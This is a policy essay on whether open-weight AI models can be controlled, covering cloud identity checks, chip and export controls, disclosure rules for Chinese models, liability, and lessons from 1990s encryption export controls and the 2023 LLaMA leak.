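In the United States, an order to take a model down could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they regard a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, which prevents expression instead of punishing it afterwards and which American courts rarely allow. According to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, Ben Vagle warns in Lawfare that losing such a case could leave the government unable to regulate the release of weights in the near term, while winning could let export officials restrict models with few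 checks on their power.

### Cloud firms and customer checks

A cloud firm has a continuing relationship with its customers, so it can learn more about them than a download site can. If it only rents out chips, it knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not what they are doing. If it runs the model for them, it receives every request and can add filters or refuse. A user can avoid those filters by running the same open-weight model on private hardware.

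Several researchers want governments to require cloud firms to verify their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Ansari points out that these checks suit training better than everyday use. A developer training a large model is easy to identify because it rents a big cluster for a long time. People using a finished model send enormous numbers of small requests, often through automated programs, and an attacker can spread them over many accounts. Recording individual requests also invades privacy much more than recording the size of a training run.

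Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring or restricting models in use and finds that commercial providers already have the basic technology for fifteen. None is adequate against a state with strong technical skills that runs the model itself. The ratings assume a commercial provider, so they are of little use for judging private copies. The Biden administration proposed that cloud firms report certain foreign customers training large models, but the proposal never took effect.

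A sudden demand for identity checks can cut off lawful users. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, as Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

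A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that if the department can regulate remote access in this way, it could reach a wide range of foreign activity that export controls have not covered before. The same order would have been much less effective for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because foreign customers turned away by American hosts could rent chips elsewhere and load the weights themselves.

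### Why the largest models are easiest to control

Cloud checks affect only people who need to rent cloud computing. K3 requires at least eleven high-end accelerators, but data centres usually install eight in each server, so an operator would in practice rent sixteen. The assumed rent in the table is $2 to $5 per chip-hour, as in earlier cost estimates.

| Model and hardware | Approximate running cost | Who might notice |
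|---|---|---|
| K3 on 64 accelerators, for many users | $128 to $320 an hour | The cloud firm |
| K3 on 16 accelerators | $32 to $80 an hour | The cloud firm |
| An 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop | About a cent an hour for electricity | Nobody |

Renting sixteen accelerators for a week would cost about $5,400 to $13,400. An organised criminal group can afford that, so the price alone is a weak barrier. Cloud firms provide a more useful control because they can refuse customers who won't identify themselves, and they have payment records that police can follow.

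A patient user can run K3 without renting accelerators. The model has 104 billion active parameters at slightly over 4 bits each, so generating one token requires reading about 55 gigabytes of weights. An ordinary server with enough memory for the whole model might read 400 gigabytes a second and produce at most seven tokens a second. A desktop computer reading the weights from a fast solid-state drive at 7 gigabytes a second would need about eight seconds per token. For 100,000 tokens of output, the server would take roughly four hours and the desktop nine days. These speeds are far too slow for a large attack, but someone who wants a single set of instructions may be willing to wait.

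These obstacles weaken as developers fit the same ability into smaller models and ordinary computers improve. Suppose the required memory is now M₀ and shrinks by a factor of s each year, while a user's machine has memory m₀ that grows by a factor of h. The model will fit on that machine after

t = ln(M₀ / m₀) / ln(s × h)

K3 takes up about 1,490 gigabytes, while a good laptop might have 32 gigabytes of memory. If the memory needed for a model as able as K3 halves each year and laptop memory grows by 20 per cent a year, such a model will fit on a good laptop after about 4.4 years. If the requirement falls fourfold each year, it will take about 2.4 years. These rates are assumptions, and rising memory prices could slow the process. Models also run faster when they use fewer weights per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with at most 16 billion active parameters, would need to read about a third as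 much per token as V4-Pro.

The newest models may keep growing, as Alibaba's plans for 5 to 10 trillion parameters suggest. If they do, cloud firms would keep some control over the most advanced abilities, while anyone with a laptop would gain access to older abilities, including some that seemed dangerous when they first appeared.

### Chips and customisation services

According to Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, Khawam's September article argues that American export controls can meaningfully reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models. Controls on the weights face legal and practical obstacles, and he expects open models to remain widely available whatever the United States does. This is one lawyer's argument in a journal, and no agency has adopted it as a programme.

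Chip controls can limit the scale of misuse even after a model has spread. One person asking questions needs little hardware, but a government running thousands of agents at once needs many accelerators. Officials and dealers can see new sales, but not what happens to chips customers already own. Smugglers have also taken some NVIDIA chips to China. Just Security concludes that the controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open releases and communities of fine-tuners spread innovation around the world.

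A customisation service can better judge its customer's purpose because it handles the training data. If someone asked it to retrain a model on millions of words about dangerous viruses, its staff could ask why. This check would stop a customer who lacks the skill to do the work alone, but a skilled one could rent a single chip instead, as Maiwald and colleagues did when they restored filtered knowledge of viral proteins for less than $80.

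### Business and government buyers

Organisations can refuse to buy products that contain a particular model. This does not stop others from misusing the model, but it can reduce a country's dependence on foreign technology and protect sensitive data.

The US Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to a November 2026 Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. Officials hope to discourage use of the models without restricting it. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have separately opened an investigation and written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

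Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model, so a firm that buys Cursor may not realise it is using Chinese AI. A disclosure rule has to specify how far back a company must trace a model's origins. It also has to define "Chinese", because some models have mixed origins. DeepSeek, for example, once retrained Meta's Llama on DeepSeek's own worked solutions, which produced a model that combined American weights with Chinese training.

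A model's origin is also a poor guide to where the data goes. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a limited number of Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers that keep its data separate. This arrangement also avoids much of the dependence that worries Sharma (2026), who argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives weights away to sell the technology around them. Moolenaar maintains that risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. One such risk is political bias in the weights, though research suggests that retrainers can remove a model's bias towards the Chinese Communist Party, according to Dog Shirt Daily's summary of a column by Uren. A useful disclosure would therefore cover who hosts the model and what tests the company has run, as well as who developed it.

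The ban on government use in the proposed China FIREWALL Act would be easier to apply because agencies can require suppliers to name their models, but an agency still has to know which models it is running. Reuters reported in September that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

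Private firms that avoid Chinese models mainly give up models that tend to be cheaper than closed American ones and are often good enough. Foreign firms that switch to American hosted models also risk Washington cutting off their access, as it did in June.

### What a ban would require

Some officials have considered stronger measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reported that the Commerce Department had considered placing several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. Reuters reported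 that, by November, officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

Such a listing mainly restricts what people send to the named company, and someone who downloads a model's weights from a third party sends the company nothing. SiliconANGLE describes a listing as an effective ban on using the companies' models without a licence, which probably overstates its effect on weights that are already public.

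In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. To reach every user, a ban would need a definition of prohibited models that covered renamed and retrained copies, and download sites and cloud firms would have to recognise those copies. Police would need extensive search powers to find copies already on private computers. Foreign governments would also have to cooperate, or people could rent the model abroad. Countries that adopted open weights so that no foreign government could switch off their AI would have the least reason to agree.

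A Just Security article on export controls for open-source models predicts that partial restrictions on public information will be porous, and favors choosing how to release each model according to its risks. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), also in Just Security, suggests that any model, American or Chinese, could be required to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the market. If a model's weights were already public, this requirement could still bind the companies that host or sell it. It would not cover private copies, but enforcing it would not require searching people's homes.

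### Liability and criminal law

The alternative to controlling access is to hold people responsible for what they do with the model. The Atlantic Council favours regulating conduct over a categorical ban on Chinese models. Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software Drupal, argues for this approach more fully in *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on his site dri.es. Under his proposal, model developers would answer for testing and release, distributors for recording where a file came from and keeping it intact, product builders for what their systems may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where car makers certify their vehicles, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

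This approach works well for a company such as Airbnb. Victims can find it, it can afford to compensate them, and it can prevent many accidents cheaply, for instance by having an employee approve large refunds that an agent proposes. Companies that cause no harm pay little beyond their precautions. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* adds that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce the foreseeable risks of ordinary use to acceptable levels.

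Deliberate misuse depends on deterrence. In the simplest account, an offender who expects to gain G, and faces a penalty S with probability p, holds back when

p × S > G

Suppose an extortionist expects to make $50,000 and regards the likely prison sentence as equivalent to losing $500,000. The threat of prison deters them if the chance of conviction is above 10 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, the expected penalty is only $5,000.

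Open weights make it easier for offenders to stay anonymous, which lowers p. When someone commits a crime with a hosted model, police can ask the provider for its records. If the offender runs a private copy, there are no provider records, so investigators have to rely on traces in the victim's systems, payments and messages. These traces are often enough, especially when the offender is careless, but a careful offender may never be brought to court.

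Even when police know who was responsible, a foreign government may refuse to extradite the offender. A civil claim against a foreign developer may also achieve little, because an American court can award damages but may be unable to seize the company's assets abroad.

The third failure is harm too large for the responsible person to pay for. Suppose a start-up has $2 million in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 million accident. The expected harm is $5 million, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $20,000. It would save money by skipping a $100,000 precaution that would remove the entire risk. Compulsory insurance could correct this for moderate harms, since insurers would charge careless companies more, but insurers limit what they will pay. Money also can't compensate people who are killed, and the threat of prison does little to deter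 an attacker who is willing to die.

Buytaert would let a government block publication of a model's weights to prevent catastrophic harm if it had clear evidence that release would make the harm much easier to cause than it already is, and that blocking release would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to do so eventually. His second condition rightly excludes bans that merely move downloads to another country. His demand for clear evidence is harder to defend, because release is irreversible and even OpenAI's extensive tests of gpt-oss could not establish the worst an attacker might achieve.

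### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, expects dangerous abilities to spread once the first developer has them. She argues that society should strengthen its defences in the time before they become widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The length of the buffer depends on the attacker. Open-weight models reach a given ability about four to eight months after the leading closed ones. A state with its own data centre can start using them as soon as the weights appear, while people limited to a laptop will usually wait longer.

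Suppose a closed model turns out to be very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and open models will match it in six months. The software's makers need two months to find and fix the flaws with the model's help, and hospitals take another nine to install the updates. Some hospitals will be exposed for five months. If the makers get access to the closed model only after three months, the exposure lasts eight. A government could shorten it by arranging early access for defenders or by paying hospitals to update faster. Testing the largest models before release also helps, because defenders can't use the six months until someone notices the new ability.

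Many defences work whichever model an attacker uses. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce dangerous sequences, and a bank can confirm an unusual transfer through a second channel. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* recommends that policymakers pay more attention to the points where AI systems interact with the world, such as identity checks, monitoring tools and security controls. The organisation's *Open Models, Closed Minds* advises keeping a mix of open and proprietary models available so that defensive tools can spread widely.

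Open access helps defenders most when they can act on what they find, because attackers can use the same tools. A large software company can fix a flaw within days, but a small clinic may have equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel treat society's preparedness as one part of a programme that also includes technical safeguards and new standards. That seems especially wise for biological threats. Building vaccine factories and improving ventilation in public buildings takes years, so a six-month buffer would help only if governments had begun the work long before the model appeared.

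## What earlier controls did to the spread of software

For most of the 1990s, American companies could readily export encryption software only if its keys were short. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the US government wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign traffic. The limit on key length, which began at 40 bits and later rose to 56, was a complexity-based threshold on software that anyone with a modem could copy.

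### A limit measured in bits

A key is a string of ones and zeros. A 1-bit key has two possible values, and each further bit doubles the number, because every existing string can continue with either a 0 or a 1. A key of n bits therefore has 2^n possible values. If the cipher has no flaw that offers a shortcut, an attacker has to try the keys one by one, and on average finds the right one about halfway through:

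average number of trials ≈ 2^n / 2 = 2^(n−1)

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of trying every key by 2^16, or 65,536. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, attacked DES, the American standard cipher, which has 56-bit keys. Its machine, Deep Crack, cost less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the key to a test message in 56 hours.

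| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at Deep Crack's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

A key of fixed length gives less protection as computers get faster. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, an attacker can break a key one bit longer for the same money after each doubling, so in 24 years (16 × 1.5) breaking a 56-bit key will cost what breaking a 40-bit key costs today. Officials who wanted to leave users with the same protection had to keep raising the limit on key length. A training-compute threshold has to be lowered over time to keep covering the same ability.

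A limit on key length is also easier to exceed than a limit on training compute. The export version of RC4, a cipher then common in web browsers, used the same algorithm as the 128-bit version and ran at the same speed. It sent 88 bits of the key unencrypted, which left 40 secret. The limit measured the effort an attacker would need to break the encryption, and a programmer could exceed it by changing a few lines of code.

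### How PGP left the country

In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished the first version of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. He gave it to friends who posted it online, and it soon reached other countries. Programmers outside the United States helped write version 2.0, which appeared in 1992 and used IDEA, a Swiss-designed cipher with 128-bit keys.

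The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. When version 5.0 came out in 1997, volunteers in Europe built the international edition by scanning thousands of pages of source code that had been legally exported in print.

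The export rules failed to keep PGP in the United States, but Zimmermann, who wrote it, spent about three years under threat of prosecution. Companies with shareholders and export sales had much more to lose than a volunteer did, and they made the software that most people used.

### From 40 bits to the relaxation of 2000

Before 1996 the State Department treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Browser makers responded by releasing a version with strong encryption for North America and one with weak encryption for everyone else. As a compromise, Lotus used 64-bit keys in the international edition of its Notes software but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could recover them, which left the agency only 40 to search for.

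In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society, companies could now export products with keys of up to 56 bits, a higher threshold than before, if they submitted a plan for adding recovery features, which would let an authorised party obtain the key. Products that already had such features could use keys of any length. Few foreign buyers wanted products with recovery features, and at the end of 1998 the department stopped requiring the plan for 56-bit products.

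In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group that later added intrusion software to its list, agreed on common limits for encryption. They stopped controlling products with keys of up to 56 bits, but began controlling mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits. Software in the public domain stayed exempt. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition of civil-liberties groups, worried that the new terms could undo some of the recent liberalisation. Its survey of national laws, *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), called export controls the most powerful remaining obstacle to the free flow of encryption. Wassenaar's members dropped the 64-bit limit in 2000.

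Congress considered several bills on encryption exports. A Senate committee approved one of them, the PROTECT Act of 1999, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no further action on it. The executive branch relaxed the controls instead. Its regulations of 14 January 2000 allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept the review before sale, reports after export, and a licence process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern.

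Public source code faced looser rules than commercial products. Anyone could post encryption source code for free public use without a review if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. In October 2000 the bureau extended this to programs compiled from such code. Since 2021, developers who use standard algorithms have not had to send the copy or address.

The change mattered most to American programmers. In *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, a guide dated five days before the new rules, Hecker (2000) explained how the old rules limited Americans' ability to join or sponsor open-source encryption projects. Netscape removed the encryption from its browser's source code before publishing it in 1998, and a group based largely in Australia soon put some back. OpenSSL, which came to secure much of the web, also grew out of a library that two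 programmers had written in Australia.

### What the product surveys counted

Opponents of the controls argued that foreign customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) lists 805 foreign products from 35 countries, found through mailing lists, trade publications and web searches. That was 149 more than a December 1997 survey had found. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES, and the researchers judged foreign products about as good on average as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

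The survey also reprints a 1998 report by a government advisory committee, describing how a German company, Brokat, profited from the export rules. German banks could not get strong encryption in the browsers that Netscape and Microsoft exported, so Brokat sold it to them. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European internet-banking market. By then encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, because Brokat had used those first sales to move into the rest of electronic commerce.

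Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), when governments were considering mandatory back doors, which would give the police hidden access. They found 865 products in 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source. A criminal who distrusted an American product could therefore switch easily. Encryption projects could also move or multiply. After the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, at least three successors appeared in three countries, and 182 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub contained copies of it.

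Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that export controls did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. The survey could not establish this, because nobody can count the products that would have existed without the controls. The controls may even have increased the number of foreign products by protecting companies such as Brokat from American competition. Only 167 of the 805 products counted as strong, so buyers had less choice than the total suggests.

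The two totals are also a poor measure of how encryption spread. The number of foreign products fell from 805 to 546 between the surveys, yet far more people used encryption in 2016 than in 1999. Both teams searched widely, but neither claimed to have found every product, and a market can have fewer products because users have settled on a few good ones. Counting products also ignores how many people use each one. If nine out of ten products are strong but the weak one has 90 per cent of the users, most users have weak encryption.

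### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

In 2015 two groups of researchers found that the export limits were still doing damage, fifteen years after the government had relaxed them. The limits had also applied to keys for RSA, a method that browsers and websites use to agree on a secret. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Factoring is much faster than trying every possible key, so RSA keys have to be longer than those in the table. The export version used 512-bit keys, and many web servers had kept it so that old foreign browsers could connect.

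In March 2015, researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi point, could intercept a browser's opening message and change it to request export-grade encryption. A server that still supported this encryption replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug in several major browsers made them accept the key although they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing, and read or alter the traffic. Scans at the time of disclosure found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply such a key. The NSA's website was among those at risk.

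In May, a partly overlapping team published Logjam, which applied the same technique to Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on a secret. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian and colleagues spent a week on a preliminary calculation for one widely used 512-bit number, after which they could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers shared that number, so that one calculation exposed connections to about 7 per cent of the million most popular websites.

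Websites and browser makers repaired both flaws fairly quickly after learning of them. By then, however, the weak option gave intelligence agencies no special advantage, because any competent criminal could exploit it. It also exposed American users, although the export rules had never required weak encryption within the United States. Repealing a rule doesn't remove the weaker version that developers built into shared software because of it.

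### What the controls achieved

Officials never expected controls to stop strong encryption for good. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says the controls were meant to delay both the spread and the use of strong encryption, and to help the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would shrink in the long run.

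By that standard the controls had some success. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged its makers from improving their products' security. The NSA had an interest in defending the controls, but the Brokat story comes from critics and supports the same conclusion. German banks had a strong reason to look for better encryption than exported browsers offered, but their customers, on their own, would mostly have used whatever encryption came with the browser.

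The length of the delay is harder to establish. Americans could get browsers with 128-bit encryption by the mid-1990s, but companies could not freely export them to most other countries until 2000, which suggests a delay of four or five years for that product. But Firefox users did not load more than half their pages over encrypted connections until early 2017, and export law can't explain the later part of that wait. Websites also had to pay for certificates, and encryption made extra work for their servers.

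The government achieved its second aim more directly, because a company that wanted to export had to show officials its product. A survey of products for sale would not detect this influence. The controls weakened security for ordinary users, cost American firms sales, and led to the flaws of 2015. Schneier and colleagues expected mandatory back doors to have a similarly uneven effect, mainly exposing people who were not worried enough about surveillance to switch products.

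### Gun files and a cryptocurrency mixer

In early May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to remove those files and nine other sets while it decided whether they needed an export licence. The group complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

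Nobody knows how many more people would have downloaded the files from the original page. To make and fire a gun, someone who downloads them also needs a suitable printer, some skill and ammunition. The takedown did not stop better designs from appearing elsewhere. In 2020 a designer in Germany published the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that needs no commercially made gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar have since built it. Defense Distributed spent years in court, so here too the publisher who had used his own name bore most of the legal burden.

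Tornado Cash gives a better measurement, because a blockchain records every transaction. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum network that hide where cryptocurrency came from. Many users deposit identical amounts into a shared pool, and each can later withdraw to a new address that an observer can't link to the deposit. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals and others had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Blockworks' *Tornado Cash sanction cooperation was “mixed,” NY Fed finds* reported that transactions fell immediately in both number and value. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, measured a 68 per cent fall in incoming funds over the first 30 days.

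*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity before and after the announcement. According to the Swiss National Bank's summary, *Regulating decentralized systems* (2024), transaction volume and user diversity fell immediately and stayed lower. But net flows (deposits minus withdrawals) into most of the pools later recovered and then exceeded their earlier level, which can happen even while fewer people use the service.

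The researchers also looked at block proposers, the operators who put forward the next batch of transactions for the Ethereum record. A proposer can refuse to include a sanctioned transaction, but the user only has to wait for one who will include it. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a New York Fed article on this part of the study, describes proposers as one of several groups that can affect access. The study found that their cooperation with the sanctions was mixed. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had no authority to sanction programs that nobody owns or can change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

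The lasting fall in use is impressive for software that nobody could switch off. But a mixer hides each user among the others, so it works less well when law-abiding people leave. An open-weight model works equally well however many people use it, so driving away most of its users would do less to hinder the rest.

### Whether code and weights are speech

The export rules were also challenged under the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and its source code, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him, holding that Snuffle's source code was expressive enough for constitutional protection even though it was also functional. The panel did not say at what point function would outweigh expression. The Ninth Circuit then agreed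 to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the government settled before the full court could rule and let Bernstein post his work. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, but other courts have often cited it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export the printed textbook chapter that contained the code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said a court could still weigh what the code does against the government's interest in controlling it. The ruling, which came three months after the government relaxed its encryption export rules, sent the case back to a lower court, and Junger never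 won a final decision that export licences for encryption code were unconstitutional.

Junger's reasoning is hard to apply to weights. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but no person wrote a model's billions of weights, and nobody can read them that way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a limit on transmitting them would target the dangerous abilities they provide rather than any message. According to the article, courts have repeatedly upheld such limits, even for source code. Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models are a form of pure speech. The first argument seems stronger for the weights alone, but it would not help a government that also tried to license research papers explaining how to train a model, because those are plainly speech.

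In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published on 28 October, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should contain First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it unclear whether weights are speech. According to Dog Shirt Daily's summary, he sees export control, which places few checks on officials, as the government's only realistic tool at present.

American courts have fairly settled requirements for such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and get a prompt ruling from a judge before any lasting ban. Later cases added that the law must give officials clear standards. A numerical threshold helps meet that last requirement, because an official can't stretch 10^26 FLOP to cover a company he dislikes as easily as he could stretch "among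 the world's ten best models". But the threshold only determines who must apply for a licence. Refusing one would require a separate standard, such as a specified result on a test of dangerous abilities, and evidence that a judge could examine.

With these protections, the government acts somewhat more slowly and less secretly. If a court later decides that weights are not speech, officials will have accepted limits they could have avoided, but that loss is modest compared with having a court strike down the whole system after a dangerous model has appeared. The protections would also shield developers from arbitrary refusals, which has some value even if the Constitution doesn't require it.

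### Where weights differ from encryption code

Encryption software and large AI models differ most clearly in the cost of creating them. One programmer wrote the first PGP, and doubling the key length of an existing program took almost no work. Training a large model costs millions of dollars, not counting the research behind it. A government that prevented one publication of PGP could expect someone else to write a substitute. Preventing the release of a leading model gains more time, because a competitor first has to find the money, chips and experienced staff. It still gains only months when another developer is close behind.

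The largest AI models also have far fewer makers than encryption products did. Hoffman and colleagues identified 512 foreign companies, in at least 67 countries, that made or distributed encryption products. Only a few developers, mostly American and Chinese, train the largest models, so an agreement among a few governments could cover nearly all of them. Without one, a national rule has the same weakness as the earlier controls, because an American restriction alone would not cover Chinese models. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that the risks will persist whatever American policy is if other capable countries don't restrict weights as well.

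PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer in 1991. The largest open-weight models need costly accelerators, which gives cloud firms and chip exporters a role that nobody had in the encryption dispute. This difference disappears for small models, which are enough to cause some serious harms. NTIA points out that people use models well below 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. A threshold aimed at the largest models does not cover these smaller ones.

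Strong encryption and open models also differ in the harm they can do. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and it harms the public indirectly, by preventing the police or an intelligence agency from reading messages. A capable open model can also protect its user, but it can be used directly in an attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists hacking, harassment, child sexual abuse images and advice to terrorists among the possible crimes. The case for restricting some models is therefore stronger than the case for limiting encryption to 40-bit keys ever was, and the restriction need not weaken everyone else's software.

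But the encryption limits worked best on people who used whatever encryption their browser came with, and an intelligence agency benefits from every such person. A similar effect on AI models could reduce harms that depend on large numbers of casual offenders, such as fake sexual images. It would do much less against a small group seeking help with a biological weapon, who, like the careful criminals in the encryption surveys, would find another copy. To stop such a group, a control has to take effect before the first copy is public.

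## What AI controls have done to diffusion so far

Few governments or companies have tried to limit who can obtain an AI model or the chips to build one, and most of the attempts are recent. Four have left enough evidence to examine: Meta's restricted release of its LLaMA model in 2023, American chip controls, a short-lived order against Anthropic in June 2026, and China's proposed limits on what its companies publish.

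### What to measure, and against what

Diffusion can mean several things, and a control may reduce one of them while increasing another.

| Measure | What the data record | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | File transfers from a public site | Whether anyone ran the model |
| Use | Tokens or requests passing through one service | Private machines and every other service |
| Capability | Test scores of the best released models | How many people use them, and unreleased models |
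| Independent makers | Organisations that can train a model themselves | How good their models are |

Whatever the measure, the effect of a control is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

effect = D₁ − D₀

Only D₁, the level of diffusion with the control in place, is observable, so D₀, the level without it, has to be estimated. Suppose the share of Chinese models on some service rises from 20 to 50 per cent after an American restriction. If low prices alone would have raised it to 45 per cent, the restriction added 5 percentage points, not 30. Most people who make claims about AI controls, on both sides, cite the rise without estimating D₀.

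### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, along with a paper explaining how it had trained them. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. Its safeguard was to check applicants before they downloaded the model, and everyone who passed then had a complete copy.

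Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. On 13 March a Stanford group presented Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA retrained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The group put the cost below $600. At the end of the month a team from several universities made Vicuna by retraining the 13-billion-parameter version on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, at a cost of about $300. To respect Meta's licence, both groups released their weights as differences from the originals. Anyone with a leaked copy could add the differences to it and get the finished model.

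The leak caused only part of this. The Stanford researchers were the kind of people Meta meant to give access to, and they would probably have made Alpaca anyway. The leak mainly gave the model to everyone else, including the hobbyists who used Gerganov's software. They would soon have had a substitute, because an institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon model with 40 billion parameters in May, and Meta published Llama 2 for commercial use in July. Judging by those releases, the leak brought forward wide access by about three to five months. The effect was larger if the leak helped persuade Meta to open Llama 2, but outsiders can't establish whether it did.

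The number of independent makers grew by a different route, through published research. According to NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, leading laboratories used Llama 2's architecture and training process to develop models of similar ability to it. Meta had described both in a paper, so keeping the weights secret would not have stopped them.

A compute threshold would not have helped either. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about an eighteenth of the EU's threshold.

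### Chip controls and Chinese training runs

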